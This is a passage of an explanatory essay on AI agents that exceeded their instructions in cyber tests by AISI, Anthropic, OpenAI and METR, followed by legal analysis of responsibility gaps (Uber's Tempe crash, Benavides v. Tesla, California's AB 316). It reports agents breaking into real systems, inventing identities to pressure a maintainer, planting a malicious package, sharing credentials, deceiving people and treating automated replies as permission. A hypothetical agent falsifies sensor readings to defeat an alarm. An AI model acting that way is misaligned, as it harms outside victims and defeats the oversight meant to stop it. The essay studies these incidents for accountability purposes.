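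AISI had made 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them (8%), an agent did something on the real internet that AISI had not sanctioned, and there were 19 such actions in all. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in the same run. The rates for each model are therefore very different from the overall 8%:

Mythos 5: 9 of 43 runs, or 21%

GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35 runs, or 3%

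the other five models: 0 of 44 runs

These runs were not fully independent. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one Mythos 5 agent deliberately left its account details in a public place for other agents taking the same test. Later agents found and used what earlier ones had left. OpenAI (2026) says Sol, in its one bad run, reused a login token that another lab's agent had left behind. Sol might have done less if AISI had tested it alone.

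In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who approve changes to the code, and invented several identities to pressure one of them into accepting its code. The maintainer refused but, like the moderator of the German wiki, had no power to stop the agent. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

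Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of its sandboxes. For this reason, the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he found the result "entirely unsurprising". AISI accepts much of the blame. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone and had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as the models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution.

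But these conditions do not fully explain the attacks. Mythos 5 also overstepped in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended, and five other models did nothing similar. That comparison is only suggestive, because those five models averaged about nine runs each, and a model that oversteps in one run out of ten could easily complete nine runs without doing so.

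It is also unclear whether the agent treated its victims as real people. In reasoning quoted by iTnews, the agent wrote that the code-sharing site GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it seems to have concluded that the developers there were part of the test.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

After these incidents, AISI tested whether OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, would do the same thing. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the test, in which language models this time simulated the entire scenario, again with Astra's filters off. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software that the target uses. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that 29.2% of Astra's runs ended in a completed attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed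 an attack in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. This result bears on the dispute about whether OpenAI could have protected Hugging Face with a simple instruction. The word "occasionally" suggests that the clearer wording helped, as Khlaaf's side would predict, but it did not stop the attacks entirely.

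Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A request for permission lets a person stop an agent in time only if a person reads it, so a company that answers such requests automatically gives up that chance.

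The test's main weakness, according to AISI, is that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. The direction of the error is hard to guess. A model might be more careful because someone is probably watching, or more reckless because nobody can get hurt.

### Misconfigured tests

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents, covering seven test runs, in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of outside organisations. One outside partner had built all the tests. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and no prompt specified which systems it was allowed to attack.

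In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had a similar name, and downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

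In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. The company has since withdrawn that explanation. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript after changing the evidence available to it. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify continuing. This explanation is more credible than the first because it reflects worse on Anthropic.

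Other Claude models responded differently to the same kind of error. An internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real, but in most reruns it continued. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, could not, and then broke into outside systems. The test's designers had apparently not provided a working way to stop.

OpenAI had a very similar accident with Irregular, a firm that tests its models' hacking ability. Irregular had invented a target whose name happened to match a real web address, and a mistake had left the test connected to the internet, so the model broke into the real website. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other labs in the same testing environment. Some of the separate disclosures may therefore come from one faulty set-up, so it would be wrong to count each as independent evidence about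 AI models.

Less is public about two other cases. AISI's September post cites an August Reuters report, based on reporting by The Information, that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. In September, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Help Net Security, the agent accessed public and non-public files.

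### METR's 44 incidents

For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", the first step in the scenario Cotra fears.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that is still being updated, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. Eighteen came from METR's own tests of what models can do, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it believes most of the 24 public cases happened in real use.

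In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overstepped and deceived someone about it. In five, the deception could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR also thinks a rogue deployment that could survive a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the abilities these agents had shown.

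The 44 cases don't show how often agents exceed their instructions, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without incident. METR chose its 18 cases as the most interesting among more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. A simpler explanation for Anthropic's share is that it publishes more detail, though its models may also misbehave more than others. A developer that published nothing would not appear in this part of the catalogue. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

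### What rate would matter

Anthropic's figures vary widely depending on which runs are counted. After finding the fourth incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work, and found nothing else as serious. If each of the seven runs counts as one transcript, the rate is about one in 69 million. But when Anthropic recreated the misconfigured test in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time.

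Neither figure applies to ordinary use. The first understates the risk, because only 9.2 million of the transcripts contained enough signs of internet access for a second check, and in most of the others the agent probably had no chance to attack anyone. The second overstates it, because Anthropic designed the simulation to bring out the behaviour.

An estimate for ordinary use has to combine how often an agent gets stuck with what it does next. Imagine an agent that finds no permitted way to finish one task in 500, oversteps in 20% of those cases, and runs behind safeguards that block nine attempts in ten:

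1/500 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 in 25,000 tasks

A service handling a million tasks a day would then have 40 unblocked incidents daily. Hacking tests provide evidence about the 20%, but not about how often people unknowingly give agents impossible work. AISI's and Anthropic's tests also ran with safeguards off, so they don't measure how often safeguards block incidents.

A developer's account of its model can also be selective. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI's launch announcement portrayed Astra as far better behaved but left out independent findings that undercut this, although OpenAI described the simulated attacks in the accompanying safety document, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI also cautions there that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

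A more useful measure would be the proportion of real tasks in which an agent knowingly exceeds its instructions, with the usual safeguards on and serious cases counted separately. Someone would also have to review a random sample of unflagged tasks, for the same reason that Toeslagen needed a random sample of benefit applications. Short tests before release are a poor substitute. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour of an earlier Anthropic model emerged only after a 24-hour review, once staff were using it internally under monitoring.

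The companies that run AI agents hold most of the records needed to measure how often the agents exceed their instructions. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, examines whether the newest models can break into a well-designed company network, but not whether they stay within the limits people give them.

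### Whether the agents had goals of their own

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) calls what AISI saw "genie behavior", which suggests the genie of folklore who grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. The term describes autonomy of means well. AISI concluded that the agent deceived people to solve the cyber range, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned task in its own incidents. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it has given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

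The Mythos 5 agent that left its account details for others comes closest to autonomy of ends, because AISI had not asked it to help anyone. But the other agents were attempting the same challenge, so helping them still served the objective AISI had set. Help among the agents that attacked Hugging Face also mostly served their assigned objective. METR found that agents plausibly had a "motive" for a rogue deployment, but that motive might be to get more computing time to finish assigned work. An agent that pursued the same unassigned aim across unrelated tasks would be stronger evidence of autonomy of ends, but neither AISI nor Anthropic has reported one.

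## The Uber crash in Tempe and the responsibility gap

The victims of the AI agents' break-ins lost data and time. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime. The crash is a good test of whether machines that learn create responsibility gaps, which are harms for which nobody deserves blame. It is a good test because investigators know to a fraction of a second what the software and the person behind the wheel were doing.

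Most of the details come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. The car could follow a mapped route by itself, but an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk.

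### What the software detected

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. It tracked her from then on with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
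| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions and from what objects of that kind usually do. Whenever it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also treated vehicles and bicycles as travelling along their lane, so it repeatedly predicted that she would stay beside the car's path when she was walking across it. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because Uber's design did not account for pedestrians who might cross away from a crosswalk.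 The software could have predicted her crossing only if it had tracked her consistently as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she was fully in the car's path, and it was too late to steer.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the software to wait for one second whenever avoiding a collision would take hard braking. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

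A rough calculation shows what the last rule could cost. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was moving at about 19.3 metres a second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared:

distance needed to stop: 19.3² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

speed after braking for 22 metres: √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres a second, or 18 mph

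Even with immediate hard braking, the car would have needed about five more metres to stop in time. Uber's rule barred hard braking when it could not prevent a collision, although braking immediately could have more than halved the impact speed. The real reduction would have been smaller, because the calculation assumes that the brakes reach full force at once, and Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up.

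The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car had no way to prioritise one system's braking commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an obvious interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system switched on, so the conflict could have been solved earlier.

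### What the operator was doing

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB found that the street lighting was good enough and that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

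According to Fox News, her lawyers said instead that while the show was playing, she was looking at a messaging app that Uber's employees used. The camera in the car recorded the direction of her gaze but not what was on the phone's screen. If the lawyers were right, she was still looking away from the road, but more of the blame for the distraction would fall on Uber, because reading the messages would have been part of her job.

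Uber had also made her job harder. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both tasks to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, so Uber knew about the problem that contributed to Herzberg's death.

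People also struggle to keep watching a machine that rarely fails. Researchers call this "automation complacency", and it gets worse as the machine becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not recognised this risk or done enough to control it.

### Who faced charges

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor assessment of risk and supervision of its operators, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The agency does not assign legal fault.

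The Maricopa County prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of Yavapai County. In a letter of 4 March 2019, eight months before the NTSB finished its report, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and sent the case back. Fortune (2019) reported that Polk wanted the police to investigate Vasquez further, and that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

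Vasquez was the only person charged. Prosecutors accused her of negligent homicide in September 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone else, to respond instantly in such a situation. Nobody could have responded to an alarm that sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road the whole time, and Herzberg had been in plain view for several seconds.

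### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally blame someone for a harm only if that person had some control over whether it happened and knew, or should have known, that it might. Goetze's *Mind the Gap* (2022) explains why Matthias thought the makers of learning machines may fail both conditions. When a computer works out much of its own program from data, people lose control over it before anyone uses the machine. The program is often so hard to interpret that its makers can't predict how it will respond to a particular situation. The person who switches the machine on may be no better able to predict or control it, and may notice the danger too late to stop it. Since the machine can't be held responsible either, there would be some harms for which nobody could be blamed.

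In a responsibility gap, nobody is to blame, which is different from failing to find the culprit. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of stepping in chewing gum on the pavement. Whoever dropped it is to blame, even if nobody ever finds out who it was.

Part of what happened in Tempe fits Matthias's description. No engineer decided that the software should classify Herzberg as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. But people at Uber had full control over the decisions to discard her earlier positions whenever the software reclassified her, to delay braking by a second, and to disable Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

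They could also have foreseen the danger. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for such people, but its software made no allowance for them. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of classifications, but blame doesn't require that. A driver who speeds past a school is to blame for hitting a child even though she could not have known which child it would be.

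The crash would have left a real responsibility gap if Uber had kept Volvo's automatic braking on, put two attentive people in the car and tested the software on thousands of people pushing bicycles, and the software had still, for reasons nobody could discover, mistaken Herzberg for a shadow and swerved into her too quickly for anyone to intervene. Matthias would then be right that nobody deserved blame. Such a case is possible and becomes more likely as systems choose more of their own steps. OpenAI's agents came closer to it than Uber's car did, because they devised an attack that no engineer had thought of, but there too, staff had seen an alert and let the test continue.

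### Sparrow on weapons

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He asked who could fairly be held responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose the wrong target. The officer who sent it out did not choose the target. The weapon cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

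Goetze gives an example in which drones mistake a mountain village for an insurgent base and shoot a girl who is talking to a friend on a walkie-talkie. Sparrow's argument is convincing about the choice of target, which no person made, but weaker about the decision to send the drones. An officer who knows that a weapon sometimes mistakes villages for bases, and sends it to a region full of villages, risks other people's lives and can be blamed for that. The same is true of the managers who put Uber's unfinished software on a public road with one person to watch it.

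Sparrow's conclusion still has some force outside war. If nobody is willing to answer for what a machine may do, that is a good reason not to use it yet. Arizona asked for very little such accountability. It did not require Uber to apply for permission or to explain how it would keep its operators attentive.

### Many hands

Much of what looks like a responsibility gap is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to determine who is responsible for what. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the problem that name in 1980, when writing about public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. In a passage that Goetze quotes, she wrote that anyone who looks for the person who should answer for an injury finds "an intricate web of causes and decisions".

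*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates the problem with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's designers had also made mistakes. Several people were responsible, which is very different from nobody being responsible.

Several parties contributed to the Tempe crash. An attentive operator would probably have avoided it, and Volvo's automatic braking would have avoided it in most of the simulations. Uber's simulation suggests that its revised software, which tracks an object's earlier positions and accounts for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, would have braked more than four seconds before impact and prevented the crash.

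These results also count against the common claim that responsibility is diluted when many people share it. If any one of the safeguards would have saved Herzberg, her death required all of them to fail, and each person responsible for a safeguard could have prevented it. Some deserve more blame because they knew more or had less excuse, but no one deserves less merely because a colleague was also careless.

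### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist M. C. Elish offered an explanation of why blame so often falls on one person anyway. She compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and the company behind it, because the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. Elish's examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, after which public attention focused heavily on the operators and pilots.

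The criminal case fits her description well. Vasquez was the person nearest to the crash and one of the least powerful people involved. She had no say in the software, the brakes or the decision to remove her colleague, and she was the only person the state prosecuted.

But Vasquez had more control than the term implies. She could have looked up at any time, and several seconds of attention would probably have prevented the crash. The Dutch officials who reviewed benefit applications, by contrast, could not have detected the model's bias however carefully they read each file. Vasquez also broke a rule she knew about, and its purpose was obvious. It was fair to prosecute her, though it may have been unjust to prosecute no one else.

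Uber had also designed its safety system to depend on the operator. The software was designed to delay for one second and not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, which made sense only if an alert person was ready to act. A company that relies on one person in this way has a strong duty to check that she is paying attention, and Uber rarely did.

### Replies to the gap

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he argues that holding someone responsible can take several forms. People can demand an explanation, an apology, compensation or a change in behaviour, and adapt these demands to new technology. This is more or less what happened after the crash. Herzberg's family received a settlement, investigators obtained a detailed explanation from Uber, Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests, and a court convicted Vasquez.

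Tigard's reply shows that people will usually find some way to respond, but not that they will respond to the right person. Flexible practices of holding people responsible can produce moral crumple zones as easily as just outcomes. If prosecutors had charged the manufacturer of Herzberg's bicycle, they would have been holding someone responsible, but the charge would have been absurd.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four gaps: in culpability (nobody deserves blame), moral accountability (nobody can explain to those affected what happened and why), public accountability (institutions do not have to explain themselves to citizens) and active responsibility (nobody sees it as their job to prevent the harm).

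This reply is the most useful because the answers for Tempe differ by type of responsibility. There was no gap in culpability. There was little gap in moral accountability, since the NTSB could reconstruct almost everything from Uber's records, though Vasquez could not have explained the car's behaviour. Public accountability was poor before the crash, when Arizona did not ask Uber for a safety plan, and much better afterwards.

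The most serious gap was in active responsibility. The Uber division that built the cars employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations handled safety alongside other duties and had no experience in safety management. Supervisors could have watched the videos and engineers could have worked on the radar conflict, but nobody was assigned to ask what would happen if the software, the brakes and the operator all failed together. An organisation can close a gap like this without solving any philosophical problem, and Uber began to do so after the crash by hiring an experienced head of safety.

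Goetze accepts that nobody may be to blame when a learning system does harm, but argues that its makers still have obligations. When a child pours hot gravy over a cousin, the parents are not to blame, yet people still expect them to apologise, help clean up and check that the cousin is all right. Goetze calls this relationship "moral entanglement", which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's behaviour begins. The makers of a learning system are entangled with it because they choose its training data, decide what it is rewarded for and judge when it is ready. They should therefore take responsibility for the harm it does by apologising, compensating the victims, explaining what went wrong and fixing the system.

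Goetze prefers this to strict liability, which makes someone pay for a harm without proof of fault, as the owners of straying cattle often must. Goetze thinks strict liability determines who pays but not what the makers morally owe. The objection is fair, but a victim's family may care more about a payment it can enforce than about the reasons for it.

Uber did several of the things Goetze recommends. It stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, settled with the family, gave investigators its data and redesigned the software. That would be about the right response to the imaginary crash, in which careful people built a car that failed for no discoverable reason. It is too lenient for the real crash, because Uber was like parents who hand a child the gravy boat after 18 earlier spills. Those parents have done something wrong themselves, so helping to clean up is not enough.

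### The verdict against Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Miami jury in 2025 blamed both the driver and the company for a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car drove through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

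Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode part of the system. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and allowed drivers to use it on roads it was not designed for. Tesla had reason to expect inattentive drivers, because after a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB had urged six manufacturers to find better ways to detect when drivers stop paying attention.

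On 1 August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone:

Tesla's share of the losses: 0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

Tesla's total: $42.6 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

McGee's share of the losses came to about $86 million, but he had already settled separately with the plaintiffs. Although the jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault, punitive damages made up more than four-fifths of what it ordered the company to pay. Tesla said it would appeal.

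The comparison is imperfect because McGee was a customer driving his own car, while Vasquez was an employee whom Uber had trained, paid and filmed, which arguably makes Uber more responsible than Tesla. The kind of court also mattered. A criminal court can only convict or acquit the people prosecutors charge, and a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A civil jury can divide fault by percentages on weaker evidence, and the Tesla jury did so without any special statute on AI. Uber settled with Herzberg's family before a jury could divide the fault for her death.

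## California's ban on the defence that the AI acted alone

The Miami jury that divided the blame between Tesla and the driver applied ordinary law. California has had a rule written for AI since 1 January 2026. A company facing a civil lawsuit there may not argue in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

### What the rule forbids and allows

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, added the rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the person suing. It therefore covers both developers and deployers, including a small shop that rents a chatbot.

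The bill defines AI as a machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs. This would cover the Dutch risk model but probably not Robodebt's fixed division calculation. Lawmakers also expected the rule to apply to social media algorithms, so a company in Meta's position could not tell a California jury that its feed had acted alone.

AB 316 removes one defence but creates no new kind of liability. A plaintiff suing for negligence must still show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and caused the harm by breaching it. The defendant may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether other people or companies were at fault.

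### The argument over the bill

Two child-safety groups sponsored the bill because they did not want to wait for the courts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes one of them, the Children's Advocacy Institute, as saying that judges took 25 years to subject Amazon's marketplace to the same product liability laws as a corner shop. The institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor, adds that AI has no insurance or bank account. A victim would therefore have nobody to collect damages from if a company could blame its AI.

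The letter also points out that the negligent owner of a dangerous dog cannot blame the dog. This comparison suggests a harsher rule than the institute was asking for. The Assembly committee lists owners of dangerous animals among those the law may hold strictly liable, however careful they were, whereas a careful company can still avoid liability under AB 316.

TechNet, an industry association, nevertheless warned that the bill could impose strict liability. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, complained that lawmakers were banning a defence before anyone had decided when plaintiffs may sue. The committee replied that the bill left the grounds for liability unchanged, and asked what recourse injured people would have if a defendant could blame its tool.

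TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce made a better objection, recorded in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). They warned that courts might read the ban as excluding all evidence about how an AI system had behaved, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The version of the bill before the committee in June 2025 contained no exceptions. The Legislature then added a subsection protecting those kinds of evidence, and the Children's Advocacy Institute reported that the Senate's amendments had ended the opposition.

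That was a large concession, because an earlier analysis for the Assembly had predicted that defendants would argue that their AI "acted unforeseeably" and had said the bill was meant to rule out that argument. The final text allows it. The ban still excludes the bare assertion that the AI acted by itself, but neither committee knew of any defendant who had won a case that way.

### Two burst pipes

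Suppose a property manager near Lake Tahoe uses an AI agent to run the heating in a block of flats and tells it to cut fuel bills. In December the agent twice shuts off the heating in empty flats, and the pipes freeze. The manager hears about both incidents and does nothing. In January the agent shuts off the heating again, a pipe bursts, and the water causes $9,000 of damage to the flat below.

The neighbour sues for negligence. The manager admits that he knew about the earlier incidents and could have set a minimum temperature. His only defence is that he never told the agent to shut the heating off completely, and that it did so by itself. Without AB 316, a court might have to consider whether the agent's choice broke the link between his carelessness and the damage. The law bars him from making that argument, so the neighbour wins.

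Now suppose the manager had been careful and had set a minimum of 10°C, tested the agent for a whole winter without trouble, and installed an alarm. The agent finds a maintenance account that the thermostat maker had left open and uses it to make a freezing flat appear to be at 12°C, so the alarm doesn't go off and the pipe bursts.

The manager still cannot argue that the agent acted alone. But he can show that no reasonable property manager would have known about the account or expected an agent to use it. He took reasonable care, so he owes nothing, and the neighbour has to bear the $9,000 herself or sue someone else. The manager may also blame the thermostat maker and the agent's developer, who had more reason to expect this kind of behaviour.

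The agent showed far more autonomy of means when it tampered with the thermostats, and the manager wins that case because an inventive agent's actions are easier to call unforeseeable than a crude one's. This defence weakens, however, each time a similar incident becomes public. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that OpenAI has notified "dozens of third parties" about what its agents did to their systems. A developer that has sent such notices will struggle to convince a jury that it could not have foreseen the next break-in.

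### A chatbot's promise and a vendor's software

The best-known attempt to use something like the banned defence was in Canada, and both California committees cited the case. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight for his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy required him to apply before the flight, so Air Canada refused him the discount. It argued that he should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

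Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. In the passage that the Assembly committee reproduces, the tribunal said the airline was in effect claiming that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". News reports attributed the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline itself. The tribunal ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt C$812.02 in damages and fees.

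*Moffatt v. Air Canada* was an easy case because the airline had published a false statement and ran both the website and the flights. A Canadian small-claims tribunal decided it, so no California court has to follow it.

*Mobley v. Workday* raises the harder question of which company is liable when one builds the software and another uses it. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, and got none. He alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, since they had allegedly delegated the rejection of applicants to it. In May 2025 she allowed the age claims to go forward as a nationwide collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over could join. She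 did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

The "agent" in *Mobley* is Workday, not its software. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf. Dickinson Wright explains that under the *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, a computer program cannot be an agent and is an instrument of the person using it.

The ban makes it harder for companies to deny responsibility for what their software does. Employers are usually not liable for things an employee does far outside her job, and the Assembly committee wondered whether the owners of rogue AI would claim the same protection. They cannot if the AI is only a tool. But treating AI as a tool also helps companies under hacking laws, which generally require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally. When an employee knowingly breaks into a computer in the course of her work,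 the law can attribute her knowledge to her employer, but a tool has no knowledge to attribute.

### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. LASST says OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as quoted in Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the suit relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted alone.

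AB 316 helps LASST only modestly, because OpenAI does not need to argue that the agents acted alone. It can argue instead that nobody at the company knew about the attack at the time. LASST could point to the warnings staff had in May and June, but knowing that agents had got online is different from knowing that they would attack Hugging Face.

Negligence looks easier to prove because it requires carelessness rather than knowledge, and OpenAI's decision to restart the tests on 7 July is good evidence of carelessness. Hugging Face is the obvious party to bring that claim, since LASST's loss is much less direct. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST says it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public. LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other companies' systems without permission.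 OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

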